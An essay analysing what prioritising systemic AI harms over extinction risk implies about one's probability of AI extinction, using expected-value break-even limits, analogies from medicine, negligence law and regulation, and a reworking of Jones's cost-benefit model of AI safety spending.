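# What Ranking Systemic AI Harms Above Extinction Implies About the Probability of Extinction

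## Ranking systemic AI harms above extinction, and the objection

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers should take priority. Some point to harms that AI already causes or seems likely to cause soon, such as discrimination by automated systems, lost jobs, mass surveillance, and the concentration of wealth and power in a few companies. Others fear that a future AI system, more capable than people and out of their control, could kill everyone. Many people worry about both, but disagree when they have to decide which should get more money, political attention or legal protection.

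A systemic harm is large-scale social damage from AI use that falls short of catastrophe, such as entrenched discrimination, job loss, concentrated power or mass surveillance. Extinction risk is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans within a stated period. The period matters because a 1% risk over a decade means a much higher yearly risk than 1% over a century. Here, "the ranking" is the claim that systemic harms deserve priority over AI extinction risk, and a "skeptic" is anyone who defends that claim, even someone who thinks extinction quite possible.

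The probabilities people give for extinction by AI are credences, meaning degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Credences enter decisions through expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

Suppose a town can afford to repair either a dam or a road junction. The dam has a 1% chance of failing next year, and a failure would kill 1,000 people. The junction is almost certain to kill four. The expected deaths next year are therefore 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 from the dam and about four from the junction. If either repair would remove its danger completely, the dam should be repaired first on this measure, even though it will very probably hold. The junction should come first if the dam's chance of failing is below 0.4%, since 0.004 × 1,000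 = 4. A councillor who accepts the other numbers and this way of comparing, but wants the junction repaired first, must therefore think the dam's chance of failing is no more than 0.4%, even if they never say so. The objection to ranking systemic AI harms above extinction applies the same reasoning to the probability of extinction.

### The ranking in its authors' words

An exchange on 30 May 2023 set out both positions. That day the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading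 AI developers.

Taken literally, the sentence does not contradict the ranking, because it compares extinction with pandemics and nuclear war and does not mention inequality or surveillance. A preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) mentioned "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" and gave a modest reason for singling out the worst of them, namely that people found those hard to raise. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also said that governments and industry should address the threat to human existence while they deal with malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment.

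The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan, who studies the effects of AI on society, replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They took "global priority" to mean the most important and most urgent problems facing humanity, and they doubted that extinction from AI was among them. "Other AI risks are as important, and are much more urgent," they wrote.

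Lazar and colleagues argued that whatever a rogue AI might do, a reckless or malicious person with AI's help is likely to do sooner. They also argued that the industry leaders who signed were asking for rules that would cement their own power, and concentrated power is among the harms the three feared most. If the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they ought to be shutting down their data centers. The three supposed that most signatories expected runaway AI only after some scientific advance that no one can foresee. People can start reducing present harms without such an advance, so Lazar and colleagues concluded that these harms "should be our priority."

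Most of this concerns likelihood, timing and what people can usefully do, and very little concerns how bad extinction would be. The three granted that it would be bad and that the progress of 2023 had perhaps made it more probable, but they didn't estimate the probability. Their appeal to urgency is weaker than it looks, because a distant danger can require work now if that work takes decades. Their better point is that a society that neglects present AI harms has little reason to trust itself with harder ones later.

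Two years later, Narayanan returned to the subject with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It argues that AI will spread slowly and stay under human control, as electricity and the internet did. The essay discusses four sources of catastrophe: accidents, arms races, misuse, and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend). It then lists systemic risks, including entrenched bias, massive job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, inequality, concentration of power, the decline of the free press, democratic backsliding and mass surveillance. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if AI is normal technology, these systemic risks become "far more important" than the catastrophic ones.

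That sentence states the ranking most clearly, though much depends on the "if" it opens with. Narayanan and Kapoor base the ranking on history. They expect the damage to come from people and organizations that use AI to advance their own interests, with the technology amplifying existing instabilities. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, with its crowded cities, harsh working conditions and exploitation. They distinguish their view from that of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has described how AI-induced damage might accumulate until it threatens humanity's survival. They think their systemic risks are unlikely to go that far. This makes the comparison hard for them, because they cannot argue that systemic harms deserve priority on the grounds that those harms will also end in extinction. Like the 2023 reply, the essay puts no probability on either kind of outcome.

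The position has since moved a little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They favor a broad range of defenses, including alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), and describe resilience (a society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover) as the most neglected of them. This claim about where more effort should go is milder than the 2025 sentence about which risks matter more.

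A blunter version of the ranking appears in the press. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Within days several technology executives were urging a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid harms everyone already knows about, including those of data centers and military AI.

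Lennard sets aside what the executives really believe. The charge that their warnings are convenient for them could be true at any probability of extinction, because a warning can serve the person who gives it and still be correct. But the word "distraction" in the headline presupposes that systemic harms rank above extinction, since a subject only distracts people if they should be attending to something else.

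### The objection

The plainest statement of the objection is a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with limited money and time. David Mathers posted it on 4 June 2024 in the thread *JWS's Quick takes*, after the thread's owner had called the case for the overwhelming importance of AI "under-argued for and under-scrutinised". Mathers, whose profile describes him as a superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) and former philosophy PhD, suspected that the true probability of AI doom was below 0.1%.

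Mathers complained about people who call themselves anti-doomers while officially accepting a risk of something like 1%. "1% is not low for human extinction," he wrote, because with about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths. That figure leaves out future generations, so the argument applies even for readers who care only about people alive now. Mathers thought that anyone who accepts the 1% and stays unworried has either made a major error or privately believes a much lower figure and avoids saying so because it sounds extreme. He thought people who really mean 1% or 5% should side with the doomers, however implausible they find the doomers' own estimates.

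The comment gives no period for the 1%, though elsewhere it refers to humanity surviving the next 100 years. If the period is a century, 80 million is somewhat too high for the expected number of people now alive whose lives would be cut short, because many of them would have died of other causes before an extinction late in the century. If the period is a decade, the figure needs little correction. Even a quarter of it would be 20 million expected deaths, so the argument still holds.

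A larger gap is that the multiplication measures only extinction, so a reader cannot tell from 80 million alone whether mass surveillance or entrenched inequality is a smaller evil. Mathers also wrote that AI safety is the top priority only if the risk is non-negligible (say, above 0.1%), no other extinction risk matches it in size and neglect taken together, the future will be enormously valuable if humanity survives, and safety work makes a real difference. He said none of these assumptions is "innocent or obvious". He added that below 0.1% people should be nervous about taking such calculations literally, because someone who says 0.09% probably cannot tell it from a figure several orders of magnitude smaller.

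Mathers's argument applies to skeptics who give a probability of extinction, which Narayanan and Kapoor decline to do. The AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years. Its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes their treatment of catastrophic misalignment as "speculative", meaning that research might show the risk to be zero. The group calls their position paradoxical because it implies that if you are uncertain enough about a danger, you should "act as if you're certain that it's safe".

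The AI Futures Project uses the coronavirus as its example. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One extrapolated from the speed of the outbreak in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The other distrusted such models and noted that most of the world, most of the time, does not change very fast. The AI Futures Project thinks the second camp mistook a lack of proof for a lack of danger, and that people who set aside AI catastrophe are repeating the mistake. It anticipates the objection that one can always pick a scare that came true and forget those that didn't, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It replies that it asks only for the best available judgment under uncertainty.

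The charge is fair against anyone who argues that we need do nothing because nobody knows the probability, but it is only partly fair against Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project concedes that it is inferring a recommendation from the passage it criticizes, which makes none explicitly. Elsewhere in the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor ask for early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more research on AI risks and a readiness to change course, which people certain of their safety would not ask for. They reject a particular set of measures, mainly restrictions on who may build or distribute powerful AI.

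### Three meanings of "priority"

How much the objection proves depends on what a skeptic means by "priority". The word can refer to how important a problem is overall, where the next dollar should go, or whether a danger justifies a burdensome restriction.

"As important" and "far more important" seem to refer to total importance, to which Mathers's multiplication applies directly. A skeptic who grants a 1% risk of extinction over the century must say what outweighs up to 80 million expected deaths. One possible answer is authoritarian rule over billions of people, made durable by AI surveillance. This would be an immense evil, and its probability may be far above 1%. Without an answer on that scale, the skeptic needs a much lower probability of extinction.

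Even a huge problem can be a poor place to spend the next dollar if nobody knows how to shrink it. Lazar and colleagues rely on this point when they say that people can reduce present harms now, and Kapoor and colleagues rely on a similar one when they call resilience neglected. To answer them, someone making the objection would also have to estimate what share of the extinction risk a given sum would remove. If a research program removed a thousandth of a 1% risk, it would prevent about 80,000 expected deaths, which few other uses of money could match. If it removed none of the risk, a skeptic could accept a 1% or even a 10% chance of extinction and still spend the money elsewhere.

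Narayanan and Kapoor treat research funding as an area where compromise is healthy. They are much stricter about requiring licenses to develop AI models, because they hold that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone could therefore consistently fund research into extinction risk and vote against licensing. A critic could still object that anyone who rejects a restriction that would lower the risk must think the reduction is not worth the burden, which again limits how probable that person can think extinction is. This limit does not follow if the restriction would not lower the risk at all. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect it would not, arguing that limiting powerful AI to a few actors would concentrate power, which is itself a systemic harm, and might make catastrophe more likely.

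Each form of the objection implies an upper limit on the probability of extinction, above which the ranking no longer maximizes expected value. Skeptics who put the probability below that limit don't need to answer the objection. The rest can respond in four ways. They can cap the priority given to extinction risk, however much is at stake. They can adopt a lexical rule, under which no amount of a lower-ranked good outweighs any amount of a higher-ranked one, and rank protection from systemic harms higher. They can hold a range of probabilities, say from zero to 1% over the century, instead of a single number that the limit could rule out. Or they can refuse to compare expected values, on the ground that the probabilities have no sound basis.

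## How a priority implies a limit on probability

The ranking stops maximizing expected value above the probability of extinction at which the expected losses on the two sides are equal. Each of the three meanings of "priority" requires a different comparison.

### Deriving the limits

Total importance needs the fewest terms. Let p be the probability that AI causes human extinction within the next century, and let L be the loss if it does, so that the expected loss is p × L, or pL. Let H be the expected systemic harm over the same century, which already allows for the chance that the harm never comes. Anyone who holds that systemic harms matter at least as much as extinction risk must think that pL is no greater than H. Dividing both sides by L gives the limit:

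p ≤ H/L

H and L have to be in the same unit. Deaths are the obvious unit for L, but most systemic harms kill nobody, so a skeptic has to say how many deaths would be equally bad. Suppose a skeptic is certain that a billion people will lose a tenth of what makes their lives worth living because of AI surveillance, and counts this as equal to 100 million deaths. If extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, about as many as are alive today, the limit on its probability over the century is 100 million divided by 8.2 billion, or 1.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote "far more important", and if that means ten times as important, the limit falls to 0.12%.

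Where the next dollar should go depends also on what the dollar can do. Suppose a sum of money could either prevent systemic harm of size S or remove a fraction r of the extinction risk. The fraction r is the money's effectiveness. Spending the money on extinction lowers the risk from p to p − rp, which prevents an expected loss of rpL. The systemic program is the better buy as long as S is at least rpL, and therefore

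p ≤ p* = S/(rL)

This p* is the implied limit, and it applies to the risk that remains after everything other people are already doing about it.

Suppose a donor can give $1 billion either to a program against systemic harms, which would prevent harm equal to 10,000 deaths, or to research on extinction risk, which would reduce this century's risk by a thousandth of its current level. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, so rL is 8.2 million and p* is 10,000 divided by 8.2 million, which is about 0.12%, or one in 820. A donor who accepts these inputs, maximizes expected value and funds the systemic program must put the risk of extinction this century at 0.12% or less.

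The inputs are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. The table gives p* for two values of r and two of L. The larger L counts the people who would never be born if humanity died out, assumed to number 10^14 (a hundred trillion).

| Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Counting 8.2 billion people | Counting 10^14 future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | one in ten million |
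| 0.001% | 12% | one in 100,000 |

If the research is a hundred times less effective, a donor can think extinction has a 12% chance this century and still fund the systemic program. If future lives count in full and r is 0.1%, the limit falls to one in ten million, unless the donor caps how much harm extinction can count for. People who agree on p can therefore disagree about the ranking because they disagree about r or L.

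Effectiveness is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it is a main input to the economist Charles Jones's model of how much to spend on reducing AI risk. It probably also falls as a field gets more funding, with the hundredth billion dollars removing less of the risk than the first, so p* rises. Someone who thinks AI safety already has plenty of money is in effect claiming that r is low.

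The formula needs r as a share of the risk, which people also confuse with a fixed reduction in percentage points. A program that cut the risk by a fixed 0.0001 percentage points would prevent 8,200 expected deaths whether the risk was 1% or 50%. The systemic program would prevent more in either case, at 10,000, so choosing it would imply nothing about p.

For a restriction, the comparison is between the policy's benefit and its own cost. Let C be everything the policy costs, including lost freedom, and let r be the fraction of extinction risk it would remove. Rejecting the policy maximizes expected value only if C is at least rpL, so

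p ≤ C/(rL)

Regulators can convert a monetary cost into deaths using the value of a statistical life, the amount they treat as worth spending to prevent one expected death. Sunstein's *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) gave the American figure as about $9 million, and it is now about $10 million. At $10 million, a licensing rule for AI developers that cost $1 billion would count as 100 deaths. If the rule removed 0.1% of the extinction risk, anyone who rejected it would have to put p at or below 0.0012% over the century.

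That is a hundredth of the donor's limit, although the sum and the effectiveness are the same. The donor could instead fund a program that prevents a death for every $100,000, far less than regulators are willing to spend, so extinction research had to prevent more expected deaths per dollar to be the better choice. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% could consistently give the billion to the systemic program and also support the licensing rule. Opponents of licensing would reply that its main drawbacks are lost freedom and the concentration of power, not the money spent. They would have to value those drawbacks at $99 billion to bring the limit back up to 0.12%, which is not an absurd sum for a rule that decides who may build such a technology.

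### The same inference in medicine, law and regulation

Doctors have used this reasoning for half a century. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor who has no further tests to run should treat it. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain, the answer depends on the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Treatment pays when p × benefit exceeds (1 − p) × harm, which puts the threshold at

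1/(1 + benefit/harm)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. A doctor who accepts that ratio and withholds treatment either thinks the disease is less than 10% likely or is making a mistake by this standard.

Preventive treatment is closer to the AI case because the danger is in the future and the remedy removes only part of it. Djulbegovic and Hozo's group used the example of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots but makes bleeding more likely. In a trial with patients who had already had one clot, 42 of 594 on a placebo had another (7.1%), compared with 8 of 602 on the drug (1.3%). The drug therefore removed about 81% of the risk, but it raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the chance of another clot is above 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. This is the same formula, S/(rL), where S is the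 bleeding a patient avoids by refusing the drug, r is the drug's effectiveness, and L is one clot.

The threshold depends on the patient's values. Most patients regard a bleed as about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and for them the threshold is 0.3%. If a patient refuses the drug, a doctor who doesn't know how that patient weighs bleeds against clots can't tell which of these limits the refusal implies.

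American negligence law contains a version of this limit. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose and sank while the man employed to watch it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is at fault for skipping a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, times the injury, L. An owner who leaves a barge unwatched is not at fault only if P is no more than B/L. If a day's watchman costs $50 and the barge and its cargo are worth $50,000, that limit is 0.1% for the day. This is the formula for restrictions with r set at 1, which assumes that a watchman would certainly save the barge.

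Under Hand's test, either the probability of harm was below the limit or the owner should have paid for the watchman, so a court doesn't need to find out what the owner believed. Mathers's objection is more ambitious, since Mathers takes a person's lack of worry as a clue to the probability they privately hold.

Regulators call this method break-even or threshold analysis, and use it when they can't measure some cost or benefit. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal rulemaking, recommends it in Circular A-4, its guidance on analyzing regulations. The 2003 version, reinstated in January 2025, tells agencies to work out how small an unmeasured benefit could be before the rule would no longer be worth its cost.

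Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, gives the example of a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost between $546 million and $620 million and to bring measurable benefits of $265 million to $396 million. On most reasonable assumptions, those benefits fell at least $200 million short of the cost. The department went ahead, pointing among other things to the very young children at risk and to the anguish of parents who back over their own child. It did no formal break-even analysis, but its decision made sense only if the unmeasured benefits were worth at least the shortfall. At $9 million per statistical life, $200 million is equivalent to about 22 lives. The same arithmetic that gives a minimum value for the unmeasured benefits here gives a maximum probability of extinction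 when applied to the ranking of AI harms.

The closest example to the AI dispute is a critique of counterterrorism spending. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) calculated how many attacks would justify the roughly $75 billion a year that the United States had added to its domestic counterterrorism budget since September 11, 2001. They assumed that the money halved the risk. An attack like the 2005 London bombings costs about $5 billion at the high end of the estimates, so the added spending would break even only if, without any security measures, there would be 75/(0.5 × 5) = 30 such attacks a year. For attacks on the scale of September 11, at $200 billion each, the break-even rate is three every four years. In the twelve years after September 11, they counted 54 cases of Islamist plots or attacks in the United States, with 19 people killed, and they concluded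 that the spending increase was too large.

The same method can support either side. Mathers uses it to argue that people who aren't alarmed must hold an implausibly low probability, while Mueller and Stewart use it to argue that people who support an expensive defense must hold an implausibly high one.

The usefulness of this method depends on whether anyone can check the resulting probability. Mueller and Stewart also considered a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station in New York, with losses of $5 trillion. Here the $75 billion breaks even at a 3% chance of attack per year, again assuming that it halves the risk. They think the real chance is very small, but their record of plots can't establish that. Even with no security measures, a 3% yearly chance would leave a 69% chance of twelve years without such an attack. An absence of attacks can rule out a rate of thirty London bombings a year,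 but it is weak evidence about the probability of a rare catastrophe, including extinction by AI.

The legal scholar Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, replied to Sunstein that break-even analysis may fail in the hard cases it is meant for. Agencies use it when they can't estimate a risk, but they may be no better at judging whether the risk exceeds a threshold. Farber adds that groups tend to play down unlikely disasters, and lists dangers that officials failed to foresee, including a tsunami causing nuclear meltdowns. Someone with no idea how probable extinction is may also have no idea whether the probability is above 0.12%. This makes it difficult to use the limit to settle the dispute, though deriving the limit doesn't require an estimate of p.

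Farber also warns against basing a decision only on the most likely level of harm, because this ignores what he calls tail risks. The most likely harm may be well below the break-even point while a small chance remains of harm far above it. Suppose a skeptic sees a 90% chance that the extinction risk over the century is zero and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The skeptic's most likely figure is zero, but the credence to use in the formula is the average, 0.5%, which is about four times the donor's limit.

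### What a choice cannot reveal

If a donor who maximizes expected value gives $1 billion to the systemic program, an observer can infer only that rpL is no greater than S. This inequality does not by itself limit p.

Three hypothetical donors all make that choice. Ana puts the extinction risk over the century at 0.1% and accepts the example's other inputs, so she expects the research to prevent 8,200 deaths, fewer than the systemic program's 10,000. Ben puts the risk at 10% but thinks the money would remove only 0.001% of it, so he also expects the research to prevent 8,200 deaths. Carla puts the risk at 1% and accepts that the money would remove 0.1% of it. She expects the research to prevent 82,000 deaths, but she values the systemic program as highly as preventing 100,000 deaths.

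Carla accepts a 1% risk and Ben accepts a 10% risk, but neither has made a major error or is hiding a lower figure, the two explanations Mathers offered. Critics could argue that Ben is too pessimistic about research or that Carla overrates the systemic program, but those different arguments would need evidence about research and systemic harm.

Someone who knew r and S exactly would still have to separate p from L. People usually infer a belief from behavior by looking at bets. If a man will pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 when it rains, he seems to think rain is 10% likely. This assumes $100 is worth the same to him whether or not it rains. If his roof leaks and he needs money most when it rains, he may pay $20 for the ticket without thinking rain is any more likely.

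The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, working with the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, studied this problem of state-dependent utility, as did the economist Edi Karni. Utility is the value a person places on an outcome, and it is state-dependent when the same prize is worth more in some states of the world than in others. Suppose a person gives extinction probability p and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. An observer can explain the same choices with any other probability q between zero and one by multiplying every utility in the extinction state by p/q and every utility in the survival state by (1 − p)/(1 − q). This leaves each product of probability and utility unchanged. The observer therefore can't identify p from the person's choices without an assumption about how utilities compare between the two states.

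We can't infer how likely a person thinks extinction is from what they would pay for a bet on it. A ticket that pays $100 if AI kills everyone is worthless, because its owner would be dead when it paid out. Someone who thinks extinction very likely and someone who thinks it impossible would both pay nothing for it.

Asking a skeptic to make a hypothetical choice avoids most of these problems. The skeptic can remove either all of the extinction risk from AI this century or a risk of exactly one in a thousand that an asteroid causes extinction over the same period. Everyone dies in both cases and both remedies work completely, so L and r cancel. Someone who would rather remove the asteroid risk must think extinction by AI is less likely than 0.1%. The question doesn't work for someone who thinks machines could carry on something of human value, because they would not consider the two losses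 equal. It also relies on people answering honestly about a choice they will never face.

Real people may not maximize expected value, which further weakens the inference. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all practicing physicians, descriptions of patients who might have a clot in the lung or a relapse of leukemia. The benefits and harms of treatment varied between descriptions, and the instructions included the treatment threshold that expected utility prescribes. Fewer participants chose to treat when the ratio of benefit to harm was lower, which any threshold model predicts. But a model that combined calculation, intuition and anticipated regret matched their decisions better than expected utility did. Using the standard formula to infer these doctors' probabilities from their choices would therefore sometimes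 give the wrong number, even though they had seen the right threshold.

So the implied limit is best read as the highest p that a skeptic can consistently hold if they accept particular values of S, r and L and want to maximize expected value. Lazar and colleagues, and Narayanan and Kapoor, have not given such values, so a critic who supplies them has to defend each one.

### Remedies that fail or backfire

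The limit does not constrain skeptics if r is zero or small enough. In the $1 billion example, p* exceeds 100% when r is below S/L, which is one part in 820,000.

If the remedy backfires, r is negative and the money makes extinction more likely. Dividing an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so the condition becomes that p must be at least S/(rL), which is negative, and every probability meets it. Without the reversal, S/(rL) would look like an upper limit that no probability could meet. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that confining powerful AI to a few actors might backfire in this way, making catastrophe more likely. If they are right about that policy, their opposition to it implies no limit on p.

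A skeptic can avoid the limit this way only if the objection applies to every available remedy, because the most effective one sets the limit. A donor who thinks licensing would backfire but that research would remove 0.1% of the risk is still bound by the 0.12% limit.

Even if nobody yet knows a remedy, r can be above zero. Suppose $1 billion of research has a 1% chance of finding a method that removes a tenth of the risk, and otherwise achieves nothing. Then r is 1% of 10%, or 0.1%, as in the example. The limit would disappear only if the chance of finding the method were below one in 82,000.

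Doubt about whether a remedy helps or harms is more damaging to the objection. Suppose a policy would either cut the extinction risk by a tenth or raise it by a tenth. If the chance that it helps is 50.5%, r averages 0.1% and the usual limit applies, but if the chance is 49.5%, r averages minus 0.1% and there is no limit. Few people could justify choosing one of these estimates over the other, and an advocate of the policy is no better able to do so than a skeptic.

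*Evaluation Techniques for Benefits and Costs That Are Difficult to Quantify*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper, describes a check for uncertain inputs. An analyst runs the calculation with effectiveness at 0% and at 100%, and can have some confidence in a conclusion that holds across the range. In the $1 billion example, 100% effectiveness gives a limit of about 0.00012% over the century, and 0% gives no limit. For most stated probabilities, the conclusion would change somewhere between the two, so where the money should go depends on r as well as p.

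The limit also depends on the difference between the two programs' effects on extinction risk. Work on systemic harms may itself reduce that risk, for instance if a society that resists concentrated power also keeps better control of its AI systems. If the systemic program removes a fraction s of the risk, it prevents spL expected deaths in addition to S, and the limit becomes S/((r − s)L). With r at 0.1% and s at 0.05%, the donor's limit doubles to about 0.24%. If s equals or exceeds r, there is no limit. Lazar and colleagues argue something close to this when they say that a society that neglects present harms is badly placed to handle later ones. The argument is less useful to Narayanan and Kapoor, because they don't expect their systemic risks to threaten survival.

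These ways of avoiding the limit depend on what money or law can achieve, so they are open only to skeptics who mean "priority" for funding or legislation. A skeptic who calls systemic harms more important overall cannot avoid the limit by showing that no remedy works, because H/L does not include effectiveness.

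## What cost-benefit models say the limit is

Two cost-benefit studies replace some of the invented inputs in the donor's example with figures that American regulators use. Their main results, like Mathers's figure of 80 million expected deaths, leave out future generations.

### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it infected or threatened. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Regulators value a life at $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 the average American produces in a year.

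That sum would buy the removal of the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do. The model therefore asks how much to spend when money removes only part of it. A single person, standing for everyone, divides an income y between consumption c and spending x on making AI safer. At the end of a period of T years, AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(x), or never will. The person chooses x to maximize

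u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

where u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings, V is the value of the life that remains after the period, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. Spending lowers the risk according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)p + φp·e^(−ax)

Here p is the extinction risk over the period if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and a measures how quickly spending removes that share. The first dollars reduce the risk the most, and even unlimited spending leaves a risk of (1 − φ)p.

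At the best level of spending, the last dollar is worth the same whether the person consumes it or spends it on safety. This is the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less, and the right side is the value of the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys.

Jones's baseline sets the risk over ten years (p) at 1% and the share of it that spending can remove (φ) at one half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that share, lowering the total risk to 0.75%. The baseline values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption at $56,000 a year, and gives no weight to future generations. The optimal policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%.

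Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. Those percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't measure the probability that safety spending is worthwhile. When the risk was drawn from 0% to 10% instead, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and only 13% of the runs gave zero. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises the more basic objection that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people and never examines its incentives.

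### The limit in Jones's model

Jones notes that zero spending would be optimal if the risk were 0.1%, or if money were five times less effective, but does not work out the exact risk at which spending stops being worthwhile. It follows from the first-order condition. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than it brings, and this is true up to

p* = 1/(aφW)

where W is the value of the remaining life, measured in income. Jones's person is 40 and has 40 years left, or 30 by the end of the decade, so W is three quarters of 180, or 135. Discounting at about 1% a year for ten years reduces it to 122. The baseline value of a is 6.93. The limit is therefore 1/(6.93 × 0.5 × 122), or about 0.24% over the decade.

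Jones's paper also gives a simpler, linear version of the condition, which puts the limit at about 0.33%. The results differ because the linear version understates how much risk the first dollars remove. The limit depends far more on how effective the spending is. If a year's GDP would remove 1% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the limit rises to about 16%.

These numbers reproduce Jones's published results, but the model mixes units, which makes them all too low. Jones measures spending in units of ten years' income, so a year's GDP is x = 0.1, but measures the value of life in units of one year's consumption. In ten-year units, a life worth 180 years of consumption is worth 18, but Jones uses 180.

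The spending in the baseline result is a bad bargain by Jones's own valuation. Someone who gives up 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years pays about $134,000. In return, the risk of extinction falls from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

Matching the units multiplies the baseline limit by ten, to 2.4% over the decade. Spending nothing is then optimal at a 1% risk. Spending 8.3% of GDP is optimal at a 5% risk instead of 0.5%, and spending 15.8% is optimal at a 10% risk instead of 1%. The table shows how the limit changes when each of the other inputs is varied separately.

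| Assumption | Optimal yearly spending at a 1% risk, as Jones counts it | Limit as Jones counts it | Limit in matched units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.59% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.73% | 7.3% |
| A year's GDP removes 1% of the removable risk | 0% | 16% | none |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.47% | 4.7% |
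| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.20% | 3.9% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.06% | 0.6% |

Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Despite the mismatch, anyone who agrees should still want heavy spending if the other inputs are right, and so should anyone who accepts a 1% risk over the decade and gives some weight to the next generation. But the claim that most cases justify spending at least 1% of GDP no longer holds for risks between 0% and 2%.

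Jones has kept that claim. In slides from August 2025, Jones repeats the baseline inputs and simulation results and adds that it is "straightforward" to justify $100 billion. The abstract of Jones's chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* includes the same 1% conclusion. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school in January, reported an average slightly above 8% of GDP and quoted Jones as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." That may well be true, but it requires either a risk higher than 1% or a more effective way of spending the money than the baseline assumes.

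Jones compares safety spending with ordinary consumption, so this limit corresponds to C/(rL). If a skeptic would instead spend the money on a program against systemic harms that yields $5 of benefit per dollar, the limit is five times as high, or about 12% over the decade in matched units.

### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask whether a particular set of policies would be worth its cost to the United States. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They consider three causes, using the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war.

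Together these make about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. A catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, which gives each American a 1.03% chance of dying in one within ten years. Shulman and Thornley lower this to about 1% to account for people who will die of something else first. This is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

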